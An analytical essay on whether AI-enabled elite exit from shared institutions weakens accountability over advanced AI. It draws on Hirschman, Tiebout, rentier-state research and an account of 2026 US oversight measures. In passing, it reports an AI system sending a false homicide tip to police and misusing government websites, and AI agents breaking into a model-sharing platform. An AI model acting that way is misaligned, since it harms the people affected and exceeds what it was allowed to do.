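# Whether cheap elite exit from shared institutions weakens accountability over advanced AI

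## Exit, voice and the oversight of AI

When an institution lets people down, they can respond with exit or voice. A father who thinks the local public school has got worse can move his daughter to a private one (exit) or complain at a school board meeting (voice). The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and social scientists have since applied them to emigration, party politics, workplaces and public services.

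Rich and powerful people tend to have more exit and more voice. They can afford private school, and the school board is more likely to return their calls. Advanced AI may make exit easier for them still if it supplies teaching, legal advice, security or household labour more cheaply than people do. The worry is that those with the most influence over government would then need it less and care less whether it works. Government now also oversees AI, through laws, agencies, courts, tests and disclosure duties that make developers and users of advanced AI answer for what they do. Cheap exit might therefore weaken oversight of the technology that made it cheap. People who study exit disagree about how likely this is, and some think the power to leave helps keep institutions accountable.

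### What the words mean

Exit means no longer relying on a shared institution, which is a service, rule system or public body that rich and poor both depend on, such as a water main, a court or a tax office. One way to exit is to move away. When a family leaves a city, the city loses the family's vote and most of the local taxes it paid.

Buying a private substitute is different because the buyer does not move away. Parents who pay school fees, neighbours who hire a guard and business partners who take disputes to a private arbitrator all remain voters and taxpayers, so they still help fund the public schools, police and courts they have stopped using.

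People can also exit through self-provision, which means supplying a service themselves, as when a household drills a well and installs a battery. The extreme form is self-sufficiency, the ability to meet one's needs without other people's labour or shared institutions. A billionaire with a generator is not self-sufficient, because someone still has to deliver the fuel. Most exit is partial; for example, a family that uses a private school still drives there on a public road.

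Voice means trying to change an institution, and it also takes several forms. Complaints, such as a patient's letter to a hospital about a long wait, help only if someone reads them and cares. Voting and organising work through numbers, as when many tenants attend a council meeting. Money and lobbying work through access, as when a property developer pays for a mayor's campaign or hires a former official to talk to current ones. Wealth matters least in voting and most in lobbying, so a rich man who no longer tries to change his children's old school may be lobbying the national government more than ever.

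A threat to leave falls between exit and voice. It is a believable warning that a person, firm or fortune will move unless policy changes. For example, a factory owner might tell the town council that he will close the plant if rates go up, and then stay because the council gives way.

That owner also belongs to the elite, meaning people whose wealth, public office or control of firms gives them far more influence than average over public decisions. The elite includes senators of modest means as well as billionaires, and the head of an AI company qualifies through both wealth and control of a firm.

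A stake is what a person stands to lose if a shared institution works badly. A household that drinks from the city main has a large stake in the water utility. A neighbour with a private well has a smaller stake, though perhaps not a trivial one, because the fire brigade also uses the main. A harm is escapable if some people can pay to avoid it while others still suffer it, as when people who can afford bottled water avoid contaminated tap water. Some harms from AI may be escapable in this sense, and others may not.

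Finally, accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A restaurant owner is accountable to a health inspector who can ask to see the fridge and can close the kitchen. A company that publishes a safety report isn't accountable if nobody can act on the report, nor is it accountable to an official who can shut it down but doesn't require it to explain itself.

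### From cheaper exit to weaker oversight

The worry about AI and elite exit is a chain of five claims:

1. AI makes exit from shared institutions cheaper.
2. Elites take the cheaper exit.
3. Their stake in shared institutions falls.
4. They withdraw support from AI oversight, or turn against it.
5. AI oversight weakens.

Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. AI might make tutoring cheaper for everyone, including public schools, in which case the gap between public and private provision need not widen. It might also do little to provide the things rich people find hardest to buy, such as a stable currency or a working court of appeal.

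A lower price does not guarantee more exit either. Billionaires could already pay for private schools, guards and doctors. If cost never held them back, a lower price will change their behaviour less than that of the merely well-off, who have less influence over AI policy. People who do leave may also keep a large stake in the institutions they left. For example, an employer whose children have private tutors still hires graduates of the public schools.

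The step from a lower stake to weaker support for oversight seems to me the least secure in theory, because it shifts from one set of institutions to another. People leave schools, clinics and power grids, and then supposedly neglect the supervision of AI developers. Someone who has lost all interest in the local school may still want a regulator to stop an AI system from breaking into her bank. Conviction can also keep people loyal to an institution they no longer use. And withdrawing support is different from being hostile, because an indifferent billionaire leaves the argument to other people instead of paying for lobbyists as a hostile one does.

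An elite that opposes oversight of AI may still fail to stop it, because voters, judges or rival elites can keep it going. If the people who leave shared institutions were the main opponents of oversight, it may be stronger without them.

An argument that needs all five claims to be true is weaker than it feels. If, for illustration, each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. But even if the argument fails, oversight can still weaken for reasons unrelated to exit. Most of the research on these claims is also about parents, patients, taxpayers and water users, many of them ordinary citizens, so applying its findings to billionaires and AI regulators is sometimes a large extrapolation.

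### Who can hold AI developers to account in December 2026

In the United States, a developer of advanced AI faces voluntary federal testing, export controls that the government has already used against one leading company, promises signed at the White House, and whatever the states and courts can enforce.

The testing scheme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking abilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A disclaimer states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or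 preclearance of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that a major developer might decline to take part in the scheme. It adds that the criteria for a covered model could be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in some other way could fall outside the scheme.

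Outsiders can't check how wide these gaps are. Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has access to it. By then the government had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. By early November the government had nonetheless declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

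Within days of the order, the government went beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced AI models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the American public lost access as well. According to Conner, the models became available again on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Reports followed on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

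Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Such criticism is unsurprising from the Center, a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, contains the same diagnosis. Contributors to the online law journal Just Security had argued that courts would quickly frustrate any compulsory permit scheme without a statute behind it. They may be right about the law, but the administration didn't need such a scheme because it had export controls. After it had used them once, OpenAI complied with a request.

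I would call this considerable power with rather less accountability. The government can impose severe consequences on an AI company. But while the framework stays secret, it is hard to establish what a company must explain, what standard officials will use to judge the explanation, and who checks the officials. The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could secretly grant early access to one political party and deny it to the other. It gives no evidence that anyone has done this, but nobody outside would know if they had.

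By contrast, the promises of 29 September involve plenty of explaining but hardly any outside consequences. That day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

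So the reports go no further than the company's own board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions under the accord. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it, without saying what they would be. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Several of the companies are also planning a standards body of their own.

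The White House qualified its hands-off approach after about three weeks. Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI systems had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The administration responded that companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm, calling this "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

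None of this is good evidence that elite exit weakens oversight of AI. The accord imposes only light oversight, and the people it covers helped to shape it. But they did so by dealing directly with the president, which is a form of voice that depends on money and access. If AI oversight in the United States is weak, elite exit is at most one possible explanation. Another is lobbying by people who have not left shared institutions.

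State governments have tried to go further. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, but a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Private parties can also take developers to court. Görgen mentions a legal advocacy group that has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A court can make a company explain itself and then pay, which satisfies both parts of the definition of accountability, but it generally acts slowly and after the harm has occurred.

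The European Union's AI Act comes closer than anything in Washington to a standing legal duty on developers. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to regulators, and the timetable adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. How much the reporting duty will achieve is uncertain because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems but not for AI models, even though this duty falls on model developers. A model is roughly the trained network itself, while a system is a product built around a model for some use.

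## The view that exit weakens oversight

The argument that exit damages institutions starts with Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman thought competition from lorries was part of the reason Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly. Lorries were even carrying groundnuts from the north of the country to ports about 800 miles away, although long hauls of bulky goods should be the easiest business for a railway to keep. Losing that business should have frightened the managers into improving the railway, but they did not improve it.

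### Why the best critics leave first

The public treasury covered the railway's losses, so the managers could lose customers without running out of money. The shippers who suffered most from late trains had switched to lorries. Without that option, they would have pressed managers and ministers until something changed. The shippers who stayed minded the delays less or had less influence.

Hirschman saw the same pattern in American public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education notice first, and those who can afford it pay for a private school. These parents could have told the school board exactly what had gone wrong. Taxes fund the school, so it can keep running after they leave.

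When a café's coffee gets worse, the customers who care most about it may be the first to leave, provided there is a better and more expensive café nearby. A price rise first drives away those who hardly cared for the coffee. Hirschman concluded that for goods whose most demanding customers leave first when quality falls, a tight monopoly might be preferable to competition, because it keeps those customers in with everybody else.

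Parents at the best private school, by contrast, have nowhere better to go, so they stay and complain if the school gets worse. Voice is therefore strongest where quality is already high, and Hirschman expected the gap between the top and the rest to widen.

This argument holds only if the people who care most can get a better substitute and the institution can survive their departure without changing. A tax-funded school or regulator often can, whereas a restaurant closes if enough diners leave.

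Loyal members delay leaving an institution even when something better is available, hoping it will recover and often trying to help it improve. A mother who attended the local school herself might spend a year pressing for a new head teacher before giving up on it. If she then threatens to leave, the board may take her more seriously than it would a parent who had always been ready to go. Hirschman thought loyalty did the most good where it looked least rational, in institutions with a close and slightly better rival, because people would otherwise leave them at the first disappointment. Loyalty can also keep people quiet, as when party members make excuses for a failing leader.

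In 1993, after the fall of East Germany, Hirschman qualified his earlier claim that exit leads to silence, and other researchers have since tested that claim with surveys and experiments.

### From parents to the rich

Shippers and parents are not necessarily powerful, but Hirschman also described a habit of exit among Americans who get ahead. The successful person "necessarily leaves his own group behind as he rises", moving to ever better neighbourhoods and perhaps later paying for some charity in the old one. Hirschman argued that when only the talented few rise this way, upper-class rule can become more secure than under rigid class separation, because the group at the bottom loses the people who might have led it.

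Robert Reich, an economist who became President Clinton's labor secretary, turned this into a warning about the whole American upper class, writing in 1991 of "the secession of the successful". The top fifth of earners, many of them lawyers, engineers and consultants who sold their skills on a world market, were moving into communities with private guards, private recreation and their own well-funded schools. Their incomes no longer depended much on how productive other Americans were. In an interview with C-SPAN, Reich traced part of the change to container ships and satellite communications, which let companies move mass production wherever it was cheapest. An executive who had needed healthy, literate workers in Ohio could now hire them elsewhere.

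Reich repeated the warning to University of Maryland graduates while in office, adding that the rich were resisting attempts to spend their taxes outside their own communities. He was describing people who had left public services and were now using their voice against them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mocked the speech as advice not to be successful and not to keep one's family safe. That criticism misses Reich's complaint about taxes, though people can want a safe street without opposing public policing. The rich have also lived apart from the poor for most of history. To show that secession weakens institutions, Reich would need evidence that support for them fell as the separation grew.

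The historian Christopher Lasch put more weight on attachment than on money. *The Revolt of the Elites*, published in 1995 after his death, argued that earlier generations of wealthy Americans had settled in particular towns and knew that their own well-being depended on them. It argued that the new professional class moved about, bought its own schooling, health cover and security, and felt little attachment to the country. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Lasch's judgement that such people have "essentially a tourist's view of the world", which is unlikely to encourage devotion to democracy. On this view, they would sooner leave an institution they disliked than help improve it.

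In Hirschman's terms, Lasch was describing an elite without loyalty. It is a vivid portrait, though hard to test.

### The AI version

The executives Reich described no longer needed workers in Ohio, but they still needed workers somewhere. Two works from 2025 are about what happens if the powerful don't need human workers at all.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that "powerful actors", mainly large organisations such as states and corporations, look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Technology companies, for example, offer employees free meals and laundry because a skilled engineer might otherwise go to a competitor. Once AI can do the engineer's job, the company no longer has a reason to offer these benefits, and the state no longer has a reason to fund the school that trained the engineer.

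*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but broader argument. It distinguishes the influence people exert on institutions deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions need them to function. A government needs citizens to pay taxes mostly without coercion, clerks to apply the law with some common sense, and soldiers to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

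Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people largely because they depend on those people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. Advanced AI will do most of that work better or more cheaply, including much of the work of soldiers and officials.
3. Those who control AI will then be able to earn money and keep power without ordinary people.
4. Votes, laws and protests will not make up for the lost dependence, because they become weaker along with it.
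5. Therefore governments and companies will stop serving ordinary people's interests.

If public agencies stop answering to the public, the ones that supervise AI developers presumably do too. Kulveit and colleagues also note that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits, and they expect those companies to gain more economic power to influence policy.

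The winners in their account need not be a human elite. A company whose managers check every decision may lose to one that hands decisions to AI, and politicians may come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. A billionaire who no longer depended on other people could end up depending on systems she did not understand. That would give her a selfish reason to want AI oversight, which counts against the expectation that elites will lose interest in it.

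### The comparison with oil states

Both works rely on a comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. An ordinary government has to tax what its citizens produce, so it gains when they are healthy and educated, and it has to bargain with them when they object. A government with oil needs only a few engineers, a pipeline and a port to raise its income. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the ruler can use oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal.

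Drago and Laine think AI companies could fund governments the way oil does in some countries. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say that if governments come to rely on AI companies to a similar degree, the resource curse is taking hold. Anyone can check this prediction against published budgets, although a large share of revenue from AI would not by itself show that a government had stopped listening to voters.

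Oil states are evidence that the public can lose its leverage when the state needs its citizens less, but they offer little evidence that the powerful will lose interest in shared institutions. Elites in oil states don't usually abandon the state, because it is their source of wealth. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle monopolises the oil income and has a strong reason to keep control of the government.

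### Doing without workers and doing without institutions

Elites could stop needing other people's labour and still need shared institutions. People who worry about AI and exit often don't distinguish between these two needs.

A woman who owned a data centre and a factory full of robots, and employed nobody, would still need the law to recognise the factory as hers and someone to enforce that law if a rival seized the factory. She would need a currency her customers could pay in and a court to hold her suppliers to their contracts. She could catch a virus, so she would also need someone to control epidemics. The more she owned, the more she would stand to lose if property law collapsed.

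Drago and Laine assume in their own forecast that much of this survives. They expect companies to keep trading land, energy and computing power with one another, states to tax AI companies, and money to buy more than ever. These activities seem to require contracts, tax offices and enforceable property rights.

Conversely, people can do without shared institutions by hiring more labour. A family in one of Reich's guarded suburbs may have left most local public services while employing a nanny, a gardener and several tutors.

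The two claims also describe different threats to oversight. If elites stop needing labour, the public loses leverage over them, because workers can't use strikes to pressure employers who rely only on machines. Elites who stop needing institutions lose their own reason to maintain them. An elite that needed courts and regulators but not workers would probably try to control those institutions rather than neglect them.

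The first claim supports the second only if AI can privately supply protection, dispute resolution and infrastructure good enough for the rich to rely on. If it can, Hirschman's mechanism could apply directly to AI oversight. A large bank that is vulnerable to hostile AI systems has reason to press for public testing of new models, and it has staff who can tell when the testing is poor. If large banks could buy defences that reliably kept those systems out of their accounts, they might stop pressing. Hospitals and small firms would still be exposed, but they have fewer experts and fewer contacts in government. The testing agency would then keep its budget but lose its best critics, much as the railway did.

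This example is hypothetical, and it depends on how well money can protect people from AI. But the situation it describes would weaken oversight more directly than a billionaire's indifference to the local school would.

### Objections and replies

Some oil-rich countries fare much better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in some oil states by the threat of revolt, because rulers who feel secure keep the money.

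Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who pays people off under threat still gains nothing from making them productive and can return to repression when the threat fades. They also expect AI to help governments detect nearly all serious threats, and autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. If they are right, AI would remove the threat that made Oman's rulers generous.

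Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine to explain. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains one of the freest and best-governed countries in the world. They reply that Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it discovered oil, and that few countries can build these quickly. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

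That finding is more hopeful for AI oversight than Drago and Laine allow. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, already has elections and independent courts, so it is closer to Norway's starting point than to Equatorial Guinea's. But the comparison with Norway is flawed because oil never replaced Norwegian workers. Voters kept their jobs, their unions and their tax payments while the oil money came in. Nobody has yet seen whether a strong democracy can survive the loss of all three.

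AI also differs from oil in a way that may help the public. An owner can leave oil in the ground without it spoiling, but an AI company must keep spending on its models or lose customers to a better or cheaper rival. Fierce competition could pass much of the gains from AI on to users and leave a small group with less easy income to live on. It would not restore the value of human work, however, and Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to prosper whichever AI company wins.

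Another objection to Drago and Laine's argument is that incentives don't settle what societies do, because laws and customs tend to persist and some powerful people care about others. Drago and Laine accept that other things matter but argue that incentives prevail in the long run. Their main evidence comes from the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industrial societies then had reason to want educated workers and freer scientists. They add that states compete, so a kind country may have to copy a harsher rival to keep up. But the changes Morris describes took generations or longer. If incentives act that slowly, voters have time to strengthen AI oversight while they still have leverage, unless AI itself speeds up the process.

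Kulveit and colleagues also argue that we can't rely on the state, the economy and public opinion to hold one another in check, because influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to sway both governments and smokers. Even well-meant remedies can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living, but the state no longer needs revenue from them.

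The tobacco example is mixed evidence, because many governments eventually restricted smoking over the objections of a very rich industry. But they did so when they still needed their citizens' votes, work and taxes.

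## The view that the power to leave strengthens accountability

Nigeria's railway could lose customers without running out of money, so its managers learned nothing when shippers left. People who defend exit are instead thinking of institutions that suffer when people or money leave, such as a town that depends on taxpayers or a monarchy that depends on revenue. The prospect of that loss gives those in charge a reason to behave well even before anyone leaves.

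### Towns that compete for residents

The economist Charles Tiebout gave this idea its standard form in 1956. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public goods such as parks and policing. People have reason to understate what a park is worth to them, because they can use it whether or not they pay. Tiebout replied in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal what they want from local government by where they choose to live, much as shoppers reveal what they want by what they buy. A family that cares about schools picks a town with good schools and high taxes, and a childless couple picks a town with neither.

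Tiebout called this "an extreme model", as the online explainer *Tiebout Model* notes. Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, lists seven conditions under which competing towns would be as efficient as competing firms. People must be able to move freely and must know what every town offers. There must be many towns, and everyone must live on dividends, so that no one is tied to a job. Each town must have a best size, and towns below it must try to attract newcomers. Finally, nothing one town does can help or harm its neighbours.

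People who live on dividends and can move anywhere are usually rich. A nurse has to live near a hospital, so she has fewer towns to choose from and less power to hold any of them accountable by leaving.

The last condition is the one that fails for AI. A town with bad schools mostly harms its own residents, who can leave, but a state that lets a developer release a dangerous model exposes everyone the model can reach, and moving to another state doesn't protect them.

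Competition between towns also provides only part of accountability. A council suffers when it loses residents, but it doesn't have to explain itself to anyone, and the families who leave don't have to tell it what went wrong.

### Wealth that can cross a border

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traces an older version of the argument to the eighteenth century, when merchants held more and more of their wealth in forms they could move. Montesquieu was especially hopeful about the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that a merchant could send abroad without leaving a trace. Because a prince could no longer suddenly seize a trader's fortune, Montesquieu thought, rulers had to govern more wisely than they had intended.

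Adam Smith made a similar point about taxes. Land is easy to see and can't be moved, but the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would leave a country whose officials pried into his affairs in order to tax him heavily. Smith observed that governments had therefore settled for very loose estimates of what such people owned. The power to leave restrained the ruler, but it also let the rich answer fewer questions. An AI developer that could easily move abroad might likewise restrain its government and face lighter duties to disclose what its models can do.

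The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien turned the older idea into a formal model, which Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, present as an account of how parliaments arose. In outline:

1. A ruler needs revenue and has to raise it from people who own different kinds of assets.
2. When the ruler taxes them, some owners can move or hide their assets and others can't.
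3. The more easily owners can do this, the less the ruler gains by simply taking what he wants.
4. Owners also care about policy, and they pay more willingly when they get the policies they prefer.
5. The ruler therefore offers owners influence over policy in return for taxes, and the owners of the most mobile assets get the best terms.

An invented example shows why the terms differ. Suppose a landowner and a merchant each own assets worth 100, and the king imposes a tax of 20 per cent. The landowner can't move the land, so the king collects the full 20. The merchant sends 60 abroad, so the king collects only 8 from the remaining 40. If the king ends a war that is bad for trade, the merchant sends away only 10, and the king collects 18 from the merchant instead of 8. The king would gain no revenue by ending a war that only the landowner opposed, because the land yields 20 either way.

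Applying this logic to England and France means comparing what each crown taxed. English kings drew heavily on wool exports and other movable goods. The French crown came to rely on the taille, a direct tax that fell mostly on peasants, who could not move their land abroad. England's Parliament gained control over taxation, while France's national assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

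England and France did diverge. Harriss's *War and the emergence of the English parliament, 1297-1360* describes how the kings of both countries made similar demands on their subjects when the Hundred Years' War began. Taxation gave Parliament a central role in England, while in France it strengthened first local autonomy and then absolute monarchy. But Harriss describes English taxation as an obligation rather than a free bargain. Parliament could not escape its duty to grant taxes for the common defence, so the Commons tried to limit them to periods of open war and to control how the king spent the money.

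Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, goes further and reverses this account, arguing that Parliament grew out of the crown's strength. The barons held their land from the king, who could summon them to Parliament and penalise them for staying away. Towns and counties had to send representatives with full power to bind them, so that they could not reject a tax afterwards. Even Magna Carta, the usual example of a king trading rights for money, followed almost two decades of extortionate demands by King John. Only two of its sixty-three articles concerned taxation, and later reissues omitted both.

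The barons were the most powerful people in England after the king, and their wealth was mostly land. Because the crown could tax them, they had a reason to organise and care about the body that set the taxes. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Boucoyannis reports that a database of more than five hundred English nobles active between 1200 and 1350 shows how much money and military service they owed. In France and Castile the crown was too weak to tax the nobility, so it bargained with towns instead, sometimes much earlier than in England, but the towns alone were not strong enough to keep the assemblies going.

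This is a serious problem for Bates and Lien's account of where parliaments came from, but a smaller one for the claim that mobile wealth can win concessions, because Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter once a representative body exists. On her account, the power to compel the strongest matters most at an early stage, and AI oversight is at that stage now. Medieval kings differ greatly from AI regulators, but their history gives little reason to expect that letting developers leave would help create a regulator.

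### Elites with less to fear

The power to leave might also help accountability by making elites less afraid of it. In an autocracy, rich people have reason to oppose democracy if they expect the poor majority to vote for heavy taxes on them. The more unequal the country, the more they stand to lose. Some theorists therefore expect democracy to come most easily at moderate levels of inequality, because the poor have little to gain by demanding it in a very equal country and the rich resist it hardest in a very unequal one.

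Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, argue that open financial borders weaken elite resistance to reform. A landowner whose whole fortune is in one estate will fight land reform, but if he has moved most of his money into foreign shares, the reform threatens much less of his wealth. Elites with scattered investments also have fewer interests in common, so they find it harder to act together against reform. Foreigners also buy some of the country's assets, including land, so fewer owners belong to the local ruling class.

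Freeman and Quinn tested the argument on a panel of countries after the Second World War, comparing autocracies that were open to international finance with those that were closed. In the closed autocracies, democratisation was most likely at middling levels of inequality, as expected. In the open ones, it became more likely as inequality rose. Financial openness made the biggest difference in the most unequal autocracies.

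These cross-country patterns don't show what any particular landowner wanted. Regimes that open their markets to foreign investors may also differ from closed ones in other ways that help democracy. Still, the contrast between the two groups would be hard to explain if being able to protect wealth abroad simply made rich people more dangerous to democracy.

In *Diaspora, Development, and Democracy* (2010), a study of emigration from India, the political scientist Devesh Kapur makes a similar argument about people. Educated Indians from the old elite were especially likely to move abroad. Kapur argues that their departure opened political space for long-excluded groups, and that those who stayed resisted these groups less because they too could leave. A Brahmin family that expects its children to work in California has less reason to fight over university places and government jobs in Tamil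 Nadu. Many other things helped lower castes gain power, including their numbers, their parties and reserved posts, so it is hard to say how much emigration contributed.

Hirschman had suggested almost the reverse for nineteenth-century Europe. Many actual or potential socialists and revolutionaries emigrated to America, and with fewer discontented people at home, governments found it safer to extend the vote. Had the emigrants stayed, their anger might have frightened governments out of reform, whereas the people who left in Kapur's case might have blocked it.

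Kapur, Freeman and Quinn agree with the writers who fear exit that people who can leave have a smaller stake in what they leave behind. Whether that harms an institution depends on whether those people had been supporting or obstructing it. For AI oversight, this means asking which powerful people now help regulators and which hinder them, and then which group is more likely to leave.

Freeman and Quinn's argument is also less reassuring about AI developers than about landowners, because it depends on elites diversifying their wealth. An AI company founder whose fortune is mostly shares in that company has a great deal to lose from regulation, wherever he keeps the shares. Elites may also accept democracy more calmly because it can no longer tax them, in which case democracy has spread while losing power over the rich.

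### When people leave and protest at once

East Germany is the best-known case of exit and voice reinforcing each other. In 1970 Hirschman treated them mainly as alternatives, since each person who left was one fewer to complain. That was roughly right for most of East Germany's history. Opponents of the regime fled west, or the regime deported them, and protest at home stayed weak.

In 1989, exit and voice rose together in East Germany, as thousands of people escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia and growing crowds marched in Leipzig and other cities. The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who saw the events in Leipzig up close, pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's model. Hirschman agreed, and in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) he reconstructed how the flight and the protests combined to bring down the regime.

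Because the mass flight was public, it showed people who had kept quiet that their neighbours were unhappy too and that the state could no longer stop them. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out. Others answered "we're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman could also mean "you won't get rid of us". A government can be glad to see a critic leave, but this one had more to fear from a crowd that said it would stay and keep complaining.

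However, departures don't always help protest. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that exit can help collective action by signalling discontent, but can also hurt it by breaking up the circles of friends through which people organise. The people who fled East Germany were mostly ordinary citizens whose government had tried hard to keep them in, and it was the party leaders who lost power. The case is therefore good evidence that mass exit can strengthen mass voice, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what happens when only the rich can leave.

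### Leaving with the help of technology

The investor Balaji Srinivasan brought Hirschman's terms to Silicon Valley in a 2013 talk to start-up founders, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*. He argued that people can change a system they dislike from inside or by building an alternative, and that the ability to build an alternative makes pressure from inside more effective. In his view, a company listens to complaints when its customers can switch, and a government should listen better when its citizens can leave. He presented the United States as a country made by emigrants, including his own father. He argued that technology would make leaving easier until people could opt out of bad policies without winning an argument about them.

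Srinivasan's 2022 book *The Network State* proposed that online communities buy land in many places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. The idea is related to the private cities that some investors now support. Srinivasan wants this choice to be open to everyone, and the internet has made some kinds of exit cheaper for people of modest means. But the people who could most easily join a new country are again those who can work from anywhere and afford to move.

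In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, which gave advocates of exit a new argument. Blockchain Commons, an organisation that promotes user control of digital identity, published an essay in response. Its author, who helped write the encryption standard TLS 1.0, argued that a capability that depends on someone's approval is a permission, which the grantor can withdraw. The author concluded that people should stop asking for kinder rules and "own the model", along with the hardware it runs on and the cryptographic keys that control it. The author also warned that without the ability to walk away, "consent collapses into coercion".

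The argument is sound within limits. If a law firm keeps a copy of a model on its own computers, neither the developer nor the government can turn that copy off remotely, and the firm can criticise either without fear of losing it. The hardware is also improving. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) mentions a chip that NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in May 2026, which can run a model of 120 billion parameters on a laptop. But she adds that the maker of an AI agent still controls it on someone else's machine if the maker writes its permissions and can revise them. Owning the laptop doesn't protect the user in that case. The user would need to own the model file, and would still depend on other people for the next model and the next chip.

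A greater difficulty is that if nobody can switch off a model, a legitimate regulator can't either. If an official orders a developer to withdraw a model that gives useful help with making a pathogen, people with private copies can keep using it. Stanger, who is also critical of the present licensing arrangements, would require people to verify their identity before using such capabilities and would leave less dangerous ones open to everyone. The essay from Blockchain Commons criticizes identity checks on frontier models as age-gating "for thought". Private ownership protects people from arbitrary power over AI by weakening all power over AI, including accountable power.

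### Whose voice gets stronger

In Bates and Lien's model, the ruler makes concessions to the people whose assets he needs and could lose. In the invented example, the merchant can stop a war and the landowner can't, although the landowner pays more tax whether or not the war goes on. The ruler doesn't take a farm labourer with no assets into account. Bates and Lien wrote that their model suggests how "specific fractions of the private sector" can gain control over public policy, and that it gives insight into the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

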